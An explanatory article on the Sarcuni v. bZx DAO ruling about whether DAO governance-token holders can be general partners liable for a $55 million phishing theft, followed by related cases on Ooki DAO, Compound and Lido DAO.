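# Sarcuni v. bZx DAO and partnership liability for code-run organizations

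## How bZx passed from a company to its tokenholders and lost $55 million, 2020 to 2022

*Sarcuni et al v. bZx DAO et al* (2023) is a decision of the US District Court for the Southern District of California about a $55 million theft from bZx, a cryptocurrency lending and trading platform. On 27 March 2023 Judge Larry Alan Burns let a negligence suit go forward on the theory that everyone who held the platform's voting tokens was a partner in its business and personally liable for its debts. Burns was deciding only whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, would support their claim, and the law firm Goodwin (2023) noted that the court made no finding of liability. Lawyers and researchers still cite the case because there was little precedent, and the order describes it as apparently the first of its kind. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023), a survey of research questions, lists it among the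 proceedings that help show how courts view members' liability. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) raises a similar question about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human supervision. It treats as unresolved the question of who is liable when an agent that holds assets and votes in a code-run organization causes harm.

### Tokens, DAOs and partnerships

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, and a token is a unit of value on that record. People keep tokens in a digital wallet and spend them with a secret code called a private key. Anyone who has the key, including a thief, can move the tokens. Blockchains also run programs called smart contracts, which can hold users' tokens and lend or trade them by fixed rules. The bZx protocol was a set of these programs, and whoever held certain private keys, called administrator keys,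 could rewrite them.

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group whose tokenholders make decisions by voting. Software on a blockchain records the votes and often carries out the decisions. Voting rights come with a governance token, a tradeable digital unit, which at bZx was called BZRX. Anyone who bought BZRX could propose changes to the protocol or uses of the treasury (the pool of assets that the tokenholders controlled), and could vote in proportion to the number of tokens they held. The bZx DAO was not fully autonomous, since individuals carried out the proposals that passed.

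Founders create a corporation or a limited liability company (LLC) by registering it with a state. The law then treats the company as separate from its owners, so creditors can go after its assets but ordinarily not the owners' houses and savings. A general partnership needs no registration and doesn't protect its owners in this way. Under the California statute that Burns applied, two or more people form one when they associate "to carry on as coowners a business for profit", whether or not they intend to. Two friends who run a food stall together without registering a company are probably in a general partnership.

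Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a creditor owed $1 million can collect all of it from whichever partner has the money, and that partner must then recover the others' shares from them. The law firm Troutman Pepper noted in *Plaintiff, Partner, or Neither* (2022) that this applies even to a partner who did nothing to cause the debt. The rule is tolerable among people who chose each other, but less obviously so among strangers who can buy in and sell out within a few minutes.

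### From company to DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZx and controlled it through bZeroX LLC, a Delaware company of which they were the only members. A second company, Leveragebox LLC, ran Fulcrum, the product that mattered most in the lawsuit. On Fulcrum, some users lent tokens for interest, and others borrowed them to place leveraged bets on prices. The fullest official account of how this worked is *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner*, a September 2022 settlement order from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. The CFTC found that Bean and Kistner alone held the administrator keys, which let them change the contracts' code, stop withdrawals and direct where the funds went. They used the keys several times to halt trading after attacks.

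bZx was attacked three times in 2020. Two attacks in February cost $630,000 and $350,000, and one in September cost $8 million, as Rubin (2021) reported for CoinDesk. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) reconstructs the attack of 18 February. The attacker borrowed 7,500 ether from bZx through a flash loan, which the borrower repays within the same transaction, and used part of it to push up the price of a dollar-linked token on the two exchanges from which bZx took its prices. The attacker then borrowed 6,799 ether from bZx against those overpriced tokens, repaid the 7,500, and kept 2,381. The September attack exploited a bug in bZx's own code. Kistner told The Block that the attacker returned the money after getting caught (*DeFi protocol bZx attacked once again, lost $8 million*), so most of the $9 million in losses in the court papers was temporary.

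Burns's order also describes at least one of the 2020 hacks as a phishing attack (a theft by deceptive message), which seems to be a mistake. The description probably comes from an imprecise sentence in the plaintiffs' complaint. The bZx post that the complaint quotes compares the 2021 phishing email to one that had hit a different user, "mgnr.io".

Through all this, bZx went on advertising its safety. The *First Amended Complaint* (2022), by the plaintiffs' law firm Gerstein Harrow, lists the promises: "Security Is Our Priority", audited contracts, an insurance fund, and a "non-custodial" design in which users kept control of their own keys and assets. Its opening paragraph says bZx's creators told users never to worry about getting hacked, which is a little unfair, because the full sentence on the homepage told users not to worry about "opaque centralized exchanges" getting hacked. But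 the complaint's underlying allegation is serious, that one password gave access to all the client funds on two of the three blockchains where Fulcrum ran.

On 3 August 2021 bZx announced that it would become a DAO, and around 23 August bZeroX handed over control of the protocol. Explaining the appeal of the change on a public call, Kistner said that lawmakers were deciding whether to make platforms like bZx register, and that when regulators asked for compliance there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". The CFTC concluded that the two founders had decided a DAO would insulate bZx from oversight. The founders settled without admitting or denying that finding, but Kistner's remark is hard to read any other way, and Burns later quoted it against them.

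The plaintiffs put the treasury at about $80 million at the time of the handover. *DAO Omnibus Funding*, the budget proposal that went to tokenholders immediately afterwards, put it at $170 million. Both figures were mostly guesses about what the DAO's own token would sell for, because the treasury was almost entirely BZRX, much of it not yet convertible into a form that anyone could sell in quantity.

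The budget of roughly $2 million a year covered developers, marketing staff, community managers and a $100,000 retainer for a law firm. The founders took no pay and told the forum that "we need to remove ourselves as a point of centralization". Two developers left the payroll because they were unsure of the legal position of someone paid by a DAO. Their concern was reasonable, as the plaintiffs would later argue that the DAO was liable for its developers' mistakes just as any employer would be.

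### The theft of 5 November 2021

Most of what is known about the theft comes from the bZx team's own post-mortem, which the plaintiffs quote at length. Someone emailed a bZx developer a Word document that looked like an ordinary attachment. It contained a malicious macro, a small program inside the document, which ran a script on the developer's personal computer and exposed the recovery phrase of the developer's wallet. The attacker emptied the wallet. According to The Record's *Hacker steals $55 million from bZx DeFi platform* (2021), the attacker also took two private keys from the same computer, one for bZx's deployment on the Polygon blockchain and one for its deployment on Binance Smart Chain. (A deployment is a working copy of the protocol on a particular blockchain.)

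From then on the attacker could act as the owner of both deployments. The security firm BlockSec, in *The Initial Analysis of the bZx Security Incident* (2021), found in the public record a call to a function that transfers ownership of a contract to a new address. Only the current owner can call that function. The attacker drained the funds in both deployments, then altered the contracts to gain access to money that users had never deposited.

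Before a smart contract can accept a deposit, the user must authorize it to withdraw that type of token from the user's wallet. Many platforms make this approval unlimited by default so that users don't have to approve every transaction. Troutman Pepper gives the example of a user who holds 10,000 units of a dollar-linked token and deposits 1,000. The other 9,000 stay in the wallet, but the contract has standing permission to take them. The original code never does so, but a thief who can rewrite the code can use that permission to take the tokens. According to bZx, only a limited number of users lost money this way.

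The third deployment, on Ethereum, was unaffected. There the DAO already held the administrator keys, and changing the protocol required a vote. One person still held the keys for the other two deployments, which the bZx team said had "not yet been transferred to the DAO". The DAO had received the Ethereum keys in August, ten weeks earlier. The CFTC's order gives the impression that it received every key then, because the order describes bZx as a set of contracts on Ethereum.

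The attack relied on a human failure at the least decentralized point in the system, so the attacker did not need a flaw in the protocol's code or a way to capture a vote. Before anyone had sued, one commenter on the bZx forum concluded that by launching without giving the DAO control of the keys, the team had given up any legal advantage it might have had from decentralization.

This helps the plaintiffs on negligence, since bZx had already protected one deployment and plainly knew how. But it complicates the argument that tokenholders should pay, because the part of the platform they controlled stayed safe, and an ordinary BZRX holder had no access to the keys that the thief took. The plaintiffs answer that the DAO was running the business by November. They say the developer was working for the DAO and held the keys as part of the job, and that the DAO was responsible for making sure one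 bad email could not cost users tens of millions of dollars.

Another security firm, SlowMist, estimated the loss at $55 million, which overstates what ordinary users lost. Rubin reported that about a quarter of the money belonged to the team and was in the wallet that the attacker emptied first. That leaves about $41 million, close to the $40 million that the plaintiffs give as the total lost by the people they wanted to represent. The stolen tokens appeared unrecoverable. A week after the theft, the security company Kaspersky attributed it to BlueNoroff, a North Korean hacking group that nobody had a realistic chance of suing successfully in San Diego.

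### The compensation plan

Within days, tokenholders were arguing on the forum about whom to repay first. The DAO held about 43 million BZRX that it could spend immediately, worth some $15 million. The *Consolidated Compensation Proposal for Victims of 5 Nov 2021 BZX Attack* estimated that this would cover less than a third of the losses on paper, and perhaps a tenth in practice, because selling it all would crash the price. The plaintiffs identify the proposal's author as the lawyer Badri Natarajan.

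The adopted *Compensation Plan*, which a tokenholder posted from wallet 0x3e7f…9a36, treated victims differently depending on what they had lost. People who had lost BZRX got all of it back from the treasury, about 20 million tokens. The development team also got its BZRX back, but in a form that would become spendable gradually until July 2024. Everyone else got "debt tokens", each with a face value of $1. A user who had lost $10,000 received 12,500 of them, and the DAO promised to buy them back over time with 30% of the protocol's fees.

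Voting ran from 18 to 21 November. Nobody voted against the plan, but only BZRX holders could vote. Natarajan concedes in the proposal that they were "essentially voting to repay themselves in full", and replies in part that holders would not pass a plan that gave them a bad deal. Other victims objected in the thread *Compensation Plan part 1 (out of 3)*. One called the sorting into groups discrimination, and another wanted equal refunds for everybody and said that anything else would be fraud.

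The plaintiffs allege that at the rate of buybacks in mid-2022, full repayment would take thousands of years. According to the CFTC, bZeroX reported about $500,000 in fees between June 2020 and August 2021, and 30% of that is a little over $120,000 a year. One forum estimate put the stolen assets other than BZRX at $20 to $25 million, or $25 to $31 million with the premium. At that level of fees, buying back the debt tokens at face value would take more than 200 years. For repayment to take thousands of years, fees would have to have collapsed since then, which is plausible for a platform that had just lost $55 million.

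The plaintiffs could also argue from the vote that the tokenholders were much like owners of the common fund, because they could award themselves payments from it.

Around 18 December 2021, the tokenholders voted to rename the organization Ooki DAO. The protocol also took the Ooki name, and holders could convert their BZRX into a new governance token, OOKI. The CFTC, which later brought its own case against Ooki DAO, found no material change in how the business ran.

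### The lawsuit

Fourteen users sued on 2 May 2022. The amended complaint of 27 June raised the number to nineteen, none of them American. Their losses ranged from $800, for a citizen of Moldova, to $450,000, for a citizen of Ukraine. Christian Sarcuni, the Italian for whom the case is named, lost about $110,000. The complaint gives the total as $1.7 million, but the individual losses it lists add up to about $1.85 million. The plaintiffs also asked to represent thousands of other victims in a class action, excluding anyone who had lost only BZRX. This exclusion fits their theory that BZRX holders are liable for the losses.

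The plaintiffs sued both DAOs, Kistner and Bean, the two founders' companies, and two investors, Hashed International LLC and AGE Crypto GP, LLC. Both investors later denied ever having held BZRX. The complaint has a single count, negligence, based on three alleged duties. The plaintiffs alleged that bZx and its partners had to keep the funds secure and supervise developers so that no single developer could give away the vital passwords. They also alleged that the developer had to guard the keys, and argued that the defendants were liable as employers for the developer's failure to do so.

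Without the partnership theory, the plaintiffs had little chance of recovering their money. The thief was out of reach. The developer, whom the complaint does not name, had also been robbed and was unlikely to have $40 million. bZeroX had transferred its assets to the DAO. The DAO was not a registered company, and its treasury held mainly a token whose price would have fallen if anyone tried to sell enough of it to pay a judgment. That left the founders and investors, whom an LLC would normally have shielded from the debt. If the DAO was a general partnership, they were personally liable, and the plaintiffs had to show only that Hashed and AGE were partners, not that either had been careless. In a statement quoted in the Blockworks article *Hacked DAO Faces Lawsuit as Users Try To Recoup Stolen Funds*, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Jason Harrow, made the broader claim that without a corporation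 or LLC, "everyone involved in a DAO's governance is liable".

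## The March 2023 ruling: why tokenholders could be partners

In July 2022 the founders, their companies and the two investors asked Judge Burns to dismiss the suit. In deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, draws every reasonable inference in their favor, and asks whether those facts would plausibly make the defendants liable. "Plausibly" is a lower standard than "probably", but it requires more than a bare possibility. The judge may ignore legal conclusions stated without supporting facts. The US District Court for the Southern District of California therefore ruled on 27 March 2023 without having heard any witnesses, and before anyone had proved who held BZRX.

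### Negligence

Partners have nothing to pay for unless the partnership itself owes something, and Burns took negligence first. The plaintiffs had to get around the economic-loss rule. People in California who carelessly harm others usually have to pay, but those who carelessly cause purely financial losses usually don't. The main exception is a "special relationship" between the two sides. Courts decide whether one exists by weighing six factors:

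- how far the transaction was meant to affect the plaintiff
- whether the harm was foreseeable
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered it
- how closely the defendant's conduct connects to the harm
- how much moral blame the conduct deserves
- whether liability would help prevent future harm

Burns found that the factors favored a duty of care. The plaintiffs were the users bZx existed to serve, they had lost specific sums, and earlier attacks had made another one foreseeable. Better security would have stopped the theft, the platform had promised safety, and a duty would encourage closer oversight of such platforms. Burns relied on *Fabian v. LeMahieu*, a 2019 ruling in which another California federal court found that five of the six factors favored a duty in a case about a theft from a cryptocurrency exchange.

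Part of this reasoning relies on a mistaken description of a 2020 hack as phishing. Burns also wrote that hackers had used the same private keys in earlier attacks, which the plaintiffs never alleged. Neither error matters much, because bZx had already protected its Ethereum deployment.

The defendants tried to distinguish *Fabian* by arguing that bZx was "non-custodial". Burns called the distinction meaningless on the facts alleged, because a thief who fooled one developer could reach all the funds supposedly in the users' custody. This seems right, since whoever can move the money has custody in the sense that matters here.

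They also argued that Fulcrum's terms of use barred the claim. But users never had to click "I agree", and the link to the terms was in small type at the bottom of the homepage, below at least eighteen other links. Burns found that the plaintiffs had no notice of the terms, so the terms didn't bind them. A platform that makes users click to accept its terms might have a stronger defense.

### Co-owners of a business for profit

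The partnership test in California Corporations Code section 16202 has three elements. The defendants did not appear to dispute two of them, that the tokenholders were an association and that bZx was a business for profit. Burns therefore said little about whether strangers who buy the same token on an exchange have "associated", and a later defendant could still contest that.

The dispute was over whether tokenholders co-owned the business. To decide co-ownership, courts look at whether the supposed partners have a right to take part in management, share profits and losses, and contribute money, property or services. The right to take part in management matters most. Profit sharing is evidence of a partnership, but the legislature removed it from the definition.

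On management, the plaintiffs alleged that BZRX holders could propose and vote on how the DAO spent its money and ran the platform. The defendants conceded that holders had some governance rights but said these covered only a narrow set of the protocol's settings. Burns answered by citing *Singleton v. Fuller*, a 1953 California case under which partners can agree to let one of them manage all or part of the business and still be partners. This reasoning is the strongest part of the order, and it fits bZx's announcement that tokenholders would become the main decision makers.

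The plaintiffs' argument about profits is weaker. They alleged that tokenholders could vote to distribute treasury assets to themselves, much as a corporation pays dividends. The defendants replied that this was speculation about what holders could do and fell well short of an agreement to share profits.

They had a point, because the passage Burns cited from Gerstein Harrow's complaint describes DAOs in general. Elsewhere the plaintiffs briefly allege that bZx's own members made distributions from the treasury, but they don't identify any dividend. Section 16202 presumes that a person who "receives" a share of a business's profits is a partner, and someone who could have voted for a payout that was never made has not received a share. Burns did not apply the presumption, and concluded only that possible profit sharing weighed in favor of a partnership.

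Burns also relied on the CFTC's settlement order, in which the agency found that people who supplied funds to bZx's lending pools received interest-generating tokens along with BZRX. That finding adds little support, because the interest was a return on lending and anyone could hold BZRX without earning it. Section 16202 also excludes interest on a loan from the presumption. Burns used the same finding to infer that tokenholders had contributed to the business. The inference holds for people who got their BZRX by funding the pools, but someone who bought it from another holder paid that holder and contributed nothing to the DAO.

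The November 2021 compensation vote was better evidence, though replacing stolen tokens is different from paying out a profit. Burns described the vote as background but did not rely on it here.

The defendants also objected that nobody had agreed to bear the DAO's losses. Burns applied an old rule that an agreement to divide profits implies an agreement to divide losses, unless the parties say otherwise. But the rule applies only when there is an agreement to divide profits, and the defendants denied that there was one.

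The defendants' last objection was that if every BZRX holder was a co-owner, every holder faced unlimited personal liability and might have to hand over evidence in a lawsuit. They called this a "radical expansion" of partnership law. Burns disagreed because the people who moved bZx to a DAO had chosen not to register it as an LLC and because, according to the CFTC's findings, the founders had made the move to escape regulation. He also quoted a 1931 decision that refused to tolerate partnerships that seek the advantages of commerce without the liabilities.

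This is a good answer to Kistner, whose remarks about regulators Burns quoted twice, but a poor one to someone who bought a few tokens later, had no say in the choice, and may never have heard of Kistner.

### Holders who never voted

Burns then wrote that "anyone holding a BZRX token is a partner in the partnership". Read literally, this covers someone who bought $50 of BZRX hoping the price would rise and never looked at a proposal. The Reuters columnist Alison Frankel (2023), in *Crypto collective token holders must face users' claims under California law*, also took the reasoning to mean that anyone eligible to vote on the DAO's governance in 2021 faced liability.

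One argument for such a broad rule is that courts look at whether someone has the right to manage, and a partner who never uses that right can still be a partner. Another is that exempting tokenholders who don't vote would give them a reason not to vote on matters such as security.

But section 16202 requires people to "carry on" a business as co-owners, which poorly describes leaving a token in a wallet. A small passive holder looks much more like a shareholder in a public company than like one of two friends running a food stall. The section also provides that part ownership of property does not by itself establish a partnership, even if the owners share profits from its use.

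Burns could have reached the same result for every defendant with a narrower rule, limited to people who took part in governance. The plaintiffs alleged that Kistner, Bean, Hashed and AGE had all taken part in decisions about the protocol. Burns inferred that they must have held BZRX, because taking part required it. The judge in a later case about Lido DAO looked for participation as well as tokens. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) cautions that courts do not all accept that every holder can be a partner.

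### Who stayed in the case

| Defendant | What the plaintiffs alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kistner | Co-founder in San Diego who took part in decisions | Stayed in |
| Hashed International | Investor in the protocol and in BZRX that took part in decisions | Stayed in |
| AGE Crypto GP | Investor in the protocol that took part in decisions | Stayed in |
| Tom Bean | Co-founder in Georgia who took part in decisions | Out, for lack of personal jurisdiction |
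| Leveragebox | Operator of Fulcrum at the time of the theft | Out, with no allegation that it held BZRX or helped run the DAO |
| bZeroX | Creator of the protocol, in control until August 2021 | Out, for the same reason |

The bZx and Ooki DAOs were also defendants, but neither filed these motions, and Burns did not dismiss the claims against them.

Burns dismissed Bean from the case for lack of personal jurisdiction, despite finding it plausible that Bean was a partner. A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant, for each defendant individually, and one partner's ties to California don't count against another. The plaintiffs alleged only that Bean knew Kistner had moved to California and discussed the business with Kistner there, which was not enough. This requirement limits the partnership theory a good deal in practice, because BZRX holders could live anywhere,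 and a plaintiff who wants to collect from one of them has to find a court with power over that person.

Leveragebox allegedly ran the trading platform, yet it was dismissed from the case while two investors remained defendants. The plaintiffs had sued everyone as partners, and Skadden's *Court Ruling Could Affect the Future Direction of DAOs* (2023) explains that they had not alleged that the two founders' companies owned tokens or took part in decisions. Kistner and Bean argued that those companies shielded them from liability. Burns rejected this because the plaintiffs were suing them as partners in the DAO, not as owners of the LLCs.

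Hashed and AGE remained defendants mainly because the case was at an early stage. Hashed asserted that an unidentified South Korean individual had made the investment. AGE asserted that it had signed a contract for future tokens, but didn't state whether it ever received any. Neither supplied evidence, so Burns had to rely on the complaint's allegations. Burns allowed either side to request limited evidence-gathering on whether Hashed and AGE had held BZRX, and noted that the court might lack jurisdiction over them if they hadn't.

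Burns decided only that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue. Whether a partnership exists is a question of fact under California law, so the plaintiffs still had to prove that there was one, that each defendant belonged to it, and that it had been negligent. Other judges are also free to disagree with Burns, because a federal trial court's ruling does not bind them. Many accounts of the case overstate the ruling. Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023) opens by saying the court held that all governance token holders "were responsible" for the losses, though the firm also noted that there was no finding of liability. Burns's unqualified sentence about "anyone holding a BZRX token" is easy to misread this way. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* warns against "hasty inferences" from a ruling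 at this stage.

### Victims who held tokens

The partnership theory is also a problem for the plaintiffs, because if every BZRX holder is a partner, a victim who held BZRX is liable for the same theft. The defendants asked Burns to strike the class action allegations on this ground. They pointed to the plaintiffs' statement that nobody in the proposed class had held "meaningful stakes" of BZRX, which sounds a lot like an admission that some had held small amounts.

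Burns replied that the phrase could also mean the named plaintiffs had held none. That reading is generous, but courts must read the complaint in the plaintiffs' favor at this stage. The defendants could raise the objection again if the evidence revealed a real conflict.

More obviously, the proposed class was flawed because it excluded people who had lost only BZRX but still included those who had lost both BZRX and ether, even though they had plainly held BZRX until the theft. The CFTC finding that Burns used against the defendants adds to the plaintiffs' problem, since it describes ordinary lenders receiving BZRX for supplying funds, and some of the plaintiffs may have been such lenders. Burns told the plaintiffs that they could revise the class definition.

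A victim who is also a partner has a harder case to win. Troutman Pepper (2022) pointed out that partners owe each other only a duty to avoid gross negligence, a much lower standard than ordinary care. Even a victim who won would be liable, as a partner, for part of the judgment. A cautious lawyer would want to check whether each client holds the DAO's tokens before filing.

### What a holder of 1% might owe

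Suppose someone held 1% of all BZRX on the day of the theft, and the plaintiffs prove everything they alleged and win $1.7 million. Every figure in this example except the $1.7 million is invented to show how the rules work.

Because partners are jointly and severally liable under *Corporations Code Section 16306* (2024), the plaintiffs can seek the whole $1.7 million from the holder.

The plaintiffs cannot collect directly from the holder right away, though. Under *Corporations Code Section 16307* (2023), a judgment against the partnership is not a judgment against a partner, so the plaintiffs must also win a judgment against the holder personally. Even then, they must ordinarily try to collect from the partnership first. Exceptions apply, for example, if the partnership is in bankruptcy or a court finds that its assets are clearly insufficient. Another exception covers partners who are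 liable in their own right. In a comment on a matching rule, the Maine Legislature gives the example of a partner who actually committed the wrong. Kistner might fit that description if the plaintiffs proved personal carelessness with the keys, but a passive holder would not.

If the plaintiffs get $200,000 from the treasury, they can collect the remaining $1.5 million from the 1% holder, provided the holder has it. The holder would then have to recover the excess over their own share from the other partners.

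The excess depends on the holder's proper share of the loss. Under *Corporations Code § 16401* (2026), partners share profits equally by default, and losses follow profits. If there were 1,000 partners, each would owe $1,500, regardless of how many BZRX tokens they held. If losses were instead split in proportion to tokens, a holder of 1% would owe $15,000. The tokenholders could argue that they had implicitly agreed to such a split by tying votes to tokens. A court might well accept this, since the default suits a firm with three partners much better than a DAO with thousands.

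When a partnership winds up and a partner doesn't pay their share of the losses, Corporations Code section 16807 requires the other partners to cover it in proportion to their own shares. Suppose each holder's share of the losses matches their share of the tokens, and only the holders of 20% of the tokens, including our 1% holder, ever pay. The 1% holder's part rises from $15,000 to $75,000. A partner who has paid too much can recover the difference from the others under the same section, but most of them may be anonymous wallet holders.

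The $1.7 million covers only the nineteen named plaintiffs. If they represented the whole class, the same holder could face a claim for about $40 million.

Liability also depends on when someone held the tokens. Section 16306 protects people who join an existing partnership from personal liability for its earlier obligations, so someone who first bought BZRX the week after the theft, or OOKI in 2022, would not be personally liable for the theft. But the section does not release a partner who sells after the debt arises, so a holder could not escape liability by selling the tokens on 6 November. The blockchain records which wallets held BZRX at the time of the theft, but not who owned the wallets.

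### After April 2023

Burns gave the plaintiffs until 10 April 2023 to file a second amended complaint, in which they could have tried to bring Bean and the two companies back into the case. There seems to be no reliable published account of whether they did so or how the suit ended. Law360's page on the case lists no news after July 2022, not even the March 2023 order, so it is poor evidence that nothing else happened.

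## How later courts and state laws treated DAO members, 2022 to 2026

### CFTC v. Ooki DAO

In September 2022, the CFTC settled with Kistner and Bean and sued the bZx DAO, by then called Ooki DAO, in federal court in San Francisco. The theft victims were also suing the organization, but the CFTC's case was unrelated to the theft. The agency alleged that the platform offered leveraged bets to the public outside a registered exchange, acted as a broker without registering, and had no program for verifying customers' identities.

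A plaintiff has to deliver the lawsuit papers to the defendant, and Ooki DAO had no office or officers to receive them. The CFTC submitted its papers through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted a notice in the forum where tokenholders debated proposals. Judge William Orrick accepted this. Several outsiders objected as friends of the court, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, which were later sued in DAO cases themselves. In December 2022 Orrick rejected the objections and held that the CFTC had adequately alleged that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association. In California, that is a group with a common purpose that can be sued in its own name even though it never registered as an entity. Orrick also told the CFTC to serve at least one identifiable tokenholder, and it served Bean and Kistner.

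No one appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO against the CFTC. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explains that appearing for the DAO could itself mark a person as part of it. The CFTC argued that members were liable for the DAO's debts, so a tokenholder with a few hundred dollars at stake had no good reason to come forward.

On 8 June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023) because the DAO hadn't responded to the lawsuit. The judgment imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. It also permanently banned the DAO from trading and from registering with the CFTC, and ordered it to take down its website. The DAO was unlikely to obey after ignoring the lawsuit, so Orrick extended the takedown order to any web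 host or domain registrar in the United States that received notice of it.

The takedowns of Ooki's web infrastructure seem to have worked, according to *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, a July 2024 proposal to another DAO's tokenholders. Collecting the money is harder, because the judgment is against the DAO alone and orders no tokenholder to pay. The judgment also did nothing for the theft victims, since a civil penalty goes to the government.

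In 2023, Ian McGinley, the CFTC's director of enforcement, called the decision "precedent-setting" and a "wake-up call". That gives too much weight to a default judgment, in which nobody contests the facts. Orrick's earlier ruling that the DAO could be sued is better authority because friends of the court had argued the other side.

In its 2022 settlement order with the founders, Bean and Kistner, the CFTC treated tokenholders as members of the DAO once they had voted their tokens. It found both founders liable on that basis for debts arising from Ooki DAO's violations. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, arguing that this would punish people for taking part in governance and discourage them from voting.

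### Houghton v. Leshner

Orrick had a second DAO case, about a lending platform called Compound and its governance token, COMP. Amanda Houghton and other buyers of COMP sued Compound's founder Robert Leshner, the company Compound Labs, several investment firms and Compound DAO itself. They claimed that COMP was an unregistered security. A security is an investment such as a share, and sellers must usually register it with the federal government before offering it to the public. Someone who buys an unregistered security can sue the seller for their money back without proving fraud.

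In September 2023 Judge Orrick refused to dismiss the Compound case. He found it plausible that Compound Labs and its associates had solicited the public to buy COMP, according to Blockworks' *Securities lawsuit against Compound founders, investors to proceed*. He left the "exact contours of liability" for summary judgment or trial, in a passage that Judge Vince Chhabria later quoted in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (N.D. Cal. 2024). The plaintiffs sued founders and professional investors who had allegedly designed, governed and promoted the project, not ordinary COMP holders.

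Andreessen Horowitz litigated the case for twenty months, and filed counterclaims against Houghton and other plaintiffs, before asking to move it to private arbitration. The firm relied on the user agreement of Coinbase, the exchange where Houghton had bought COMP. Orrick refused, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy, LLC* on 21 October 2025. The judges held that the firm had waived any right to arbitrate by litigating for so long, and that it had no such right anyway because the agreement was between Coinbase and its users.

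This Ninth Circuit ruling let the case continue before Orrick. It doesn't address whether tokenholders are partners, and the judges designated it as non-precedential. An opinion on that question would matter a lot because the Ninth Circuit hears appeals from every federal trial court in California.

### Samuels v. Lido DAO

Lido runs a staking service. Owners of ether can stake it, which means putting it up as a deposit to help confirm transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. They earn rewards, but can lose the deposit if the confirming is done dishonestly or badly. Lido pools its users' ether, passes 90% of the rewards back to them, and splits the rest equally between itself and the operators who do the confirming. Lido's share came to roughly $50 million a year. Holders of its governance token, LDO, vote to choose the operators.

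Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO in April and May 2023, sold them at a loss in June, and sued that December on the same securities theory as Houghton. His lawyers on the *Samuels v. Lido DAO, Amended Complaint* (2024) included Gerstein Harrow, the firm that had sued bZx. This time the firm argued for a narrower partnership, made up only of holders with the capacity to "meaningfully participate" in the business, which in practice meant the large ones.

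The narrower theory makes sense as a litigation strategy because it avoids the problem that the bZx plaintiffs had with victims who held BZRX. If every holder were a partner, Samuels would be one too. The defendants did argue that Samuels was equally to blame for the illegal sale, but Chhabria rejected this because nothing in the complaint suggested that Samuels had helped carry on Lido's business.

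Lido's founders were abroad or hard to find. Chhabria allowed Samuels to serve the DAO through public postings and deemed it served on 27 June 2024, according to the *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint* on Lido's forum. The DAO then had fourteen days to respond.

In July, Lido DAO's tokenholders voted on a proposal to pay up to 200,000 DAI, a token worth about a dollar, to a Delaware company called Dolphin CL, LLC and its lawyers to seek dismissal of the case. According to the proposal, staying out of court hadn't helped Ooki DAO, which the court had treated as a legal person anyway. The forum's tally lists 51.2 million LDO in favor, about 5% of all the tokens ever created, and no votes against.

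The proposal also acknowledged the risk that the plaintiff would use the appearance as evidence that Lido DAO could take part in a lawsuit. Voting to spend common funds on a lawyer could weaken the lawyer's argument that there is no organization.

Dolphin argued that Lido is autonomous software that anyone can copy and run, and that the DAO is just another set of smart contracts, which can't own or operate anything. Chhabria disagreed. Lido had allegedly made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and hired more than 70 people, and he considered these the acts of "an entity run by people". Dolphin replied that the votes were only "polls" and that Lido couldn't have employees because it wasn't a legal entity. Chhabria called the employee argument circular. He added that even if anyone could run the code, Samuels was suing the group that ran one particular copy.

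The investment firms argued that Lido didn't work like a partnership because LDO holders come and go by trading on an exchange. Under California law, a new partner needs the consent of all the others, and a partnership must buy out a partner who leaves. The firms did not, in Chhabria's words, "have the audacity to argue that Lido is just software".

Chhabria answered that these are default rules, which partners can change by agreement, even an unspoken one. Because Lido's founders had let people join by buying tokens and leave by selling them, one could infer that the founders had agreed to change the rules. This fills a gap left by the bZx ruling, where the defendants hadn't contested whether strangers who buy the same token have "associated." The inference works well for the founders, but it is harder to say what a later buyer agreed to.

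The firms also pointed out that nobody had agreed to share profits and losses. Lido had never paid its holders a profit, although the complaint alleged that it planned to. Chhabria, like Burns, treated profit sharing as evidence of a partnership, not a requirement. Two of the firms argued that each partner must have ultimate control of the business. Chhabria replied that the partnership as a whole must have control, while each partner needs only a right to take part in it.

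That left the question of which firms were in the partnership.

- Paradigm had bought 100 million LDO, a tenth of the total. Lido's website advertised the expertise it would bring to governance, and another investment firm wrote that it had "guided" Lido's development.
- Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million worth, announced that it would be a "governance participant", and at least once expressed a view on what Lido should focus on.
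- Dragonfly had bought $25 million worth, then voted its tokens in favor of selling itself more, and said it looked forward to being more active. Chhabria called this one "a closer call".
- Robot Ventures had bought an unknown part of a batch of 30 million LDO. Lido had called it a strategic partner, and one of its founders had praised Lido.

On 18 November 2024 Chhabria kept the first three in the case and dismissed Robot Ventures, because the complaint didn't allege that it had taken part in governance or had said it would. Samuels could try to bring it back if the evidence showed otherwise. As in the bZx case, the ruling was on a motion to dismiss, so nobody had yet proved that Lido was a partnership or that any of the firms belonged to it.

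The case then turned to arbitration, as Houghton's had. Donoho (2025), in *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*, reports that the court found on 3 September 2025 that the defendants had waited too long to ask for arbitration.

### Holding, voting and participating

By the end of 2024 there were three different answers to the question of who is responsible for a DAO's debts. Burns's order, read literally, covers every holder. The CFTC counted those who had voted. Samuels counted those who could participate meaningfully. The differences matter most for small holders and for large, quiet ones:

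| Tokenholder | Burns: holding | CFTC: voting | Samuels: meaningful participation |
|---|---|---|---|
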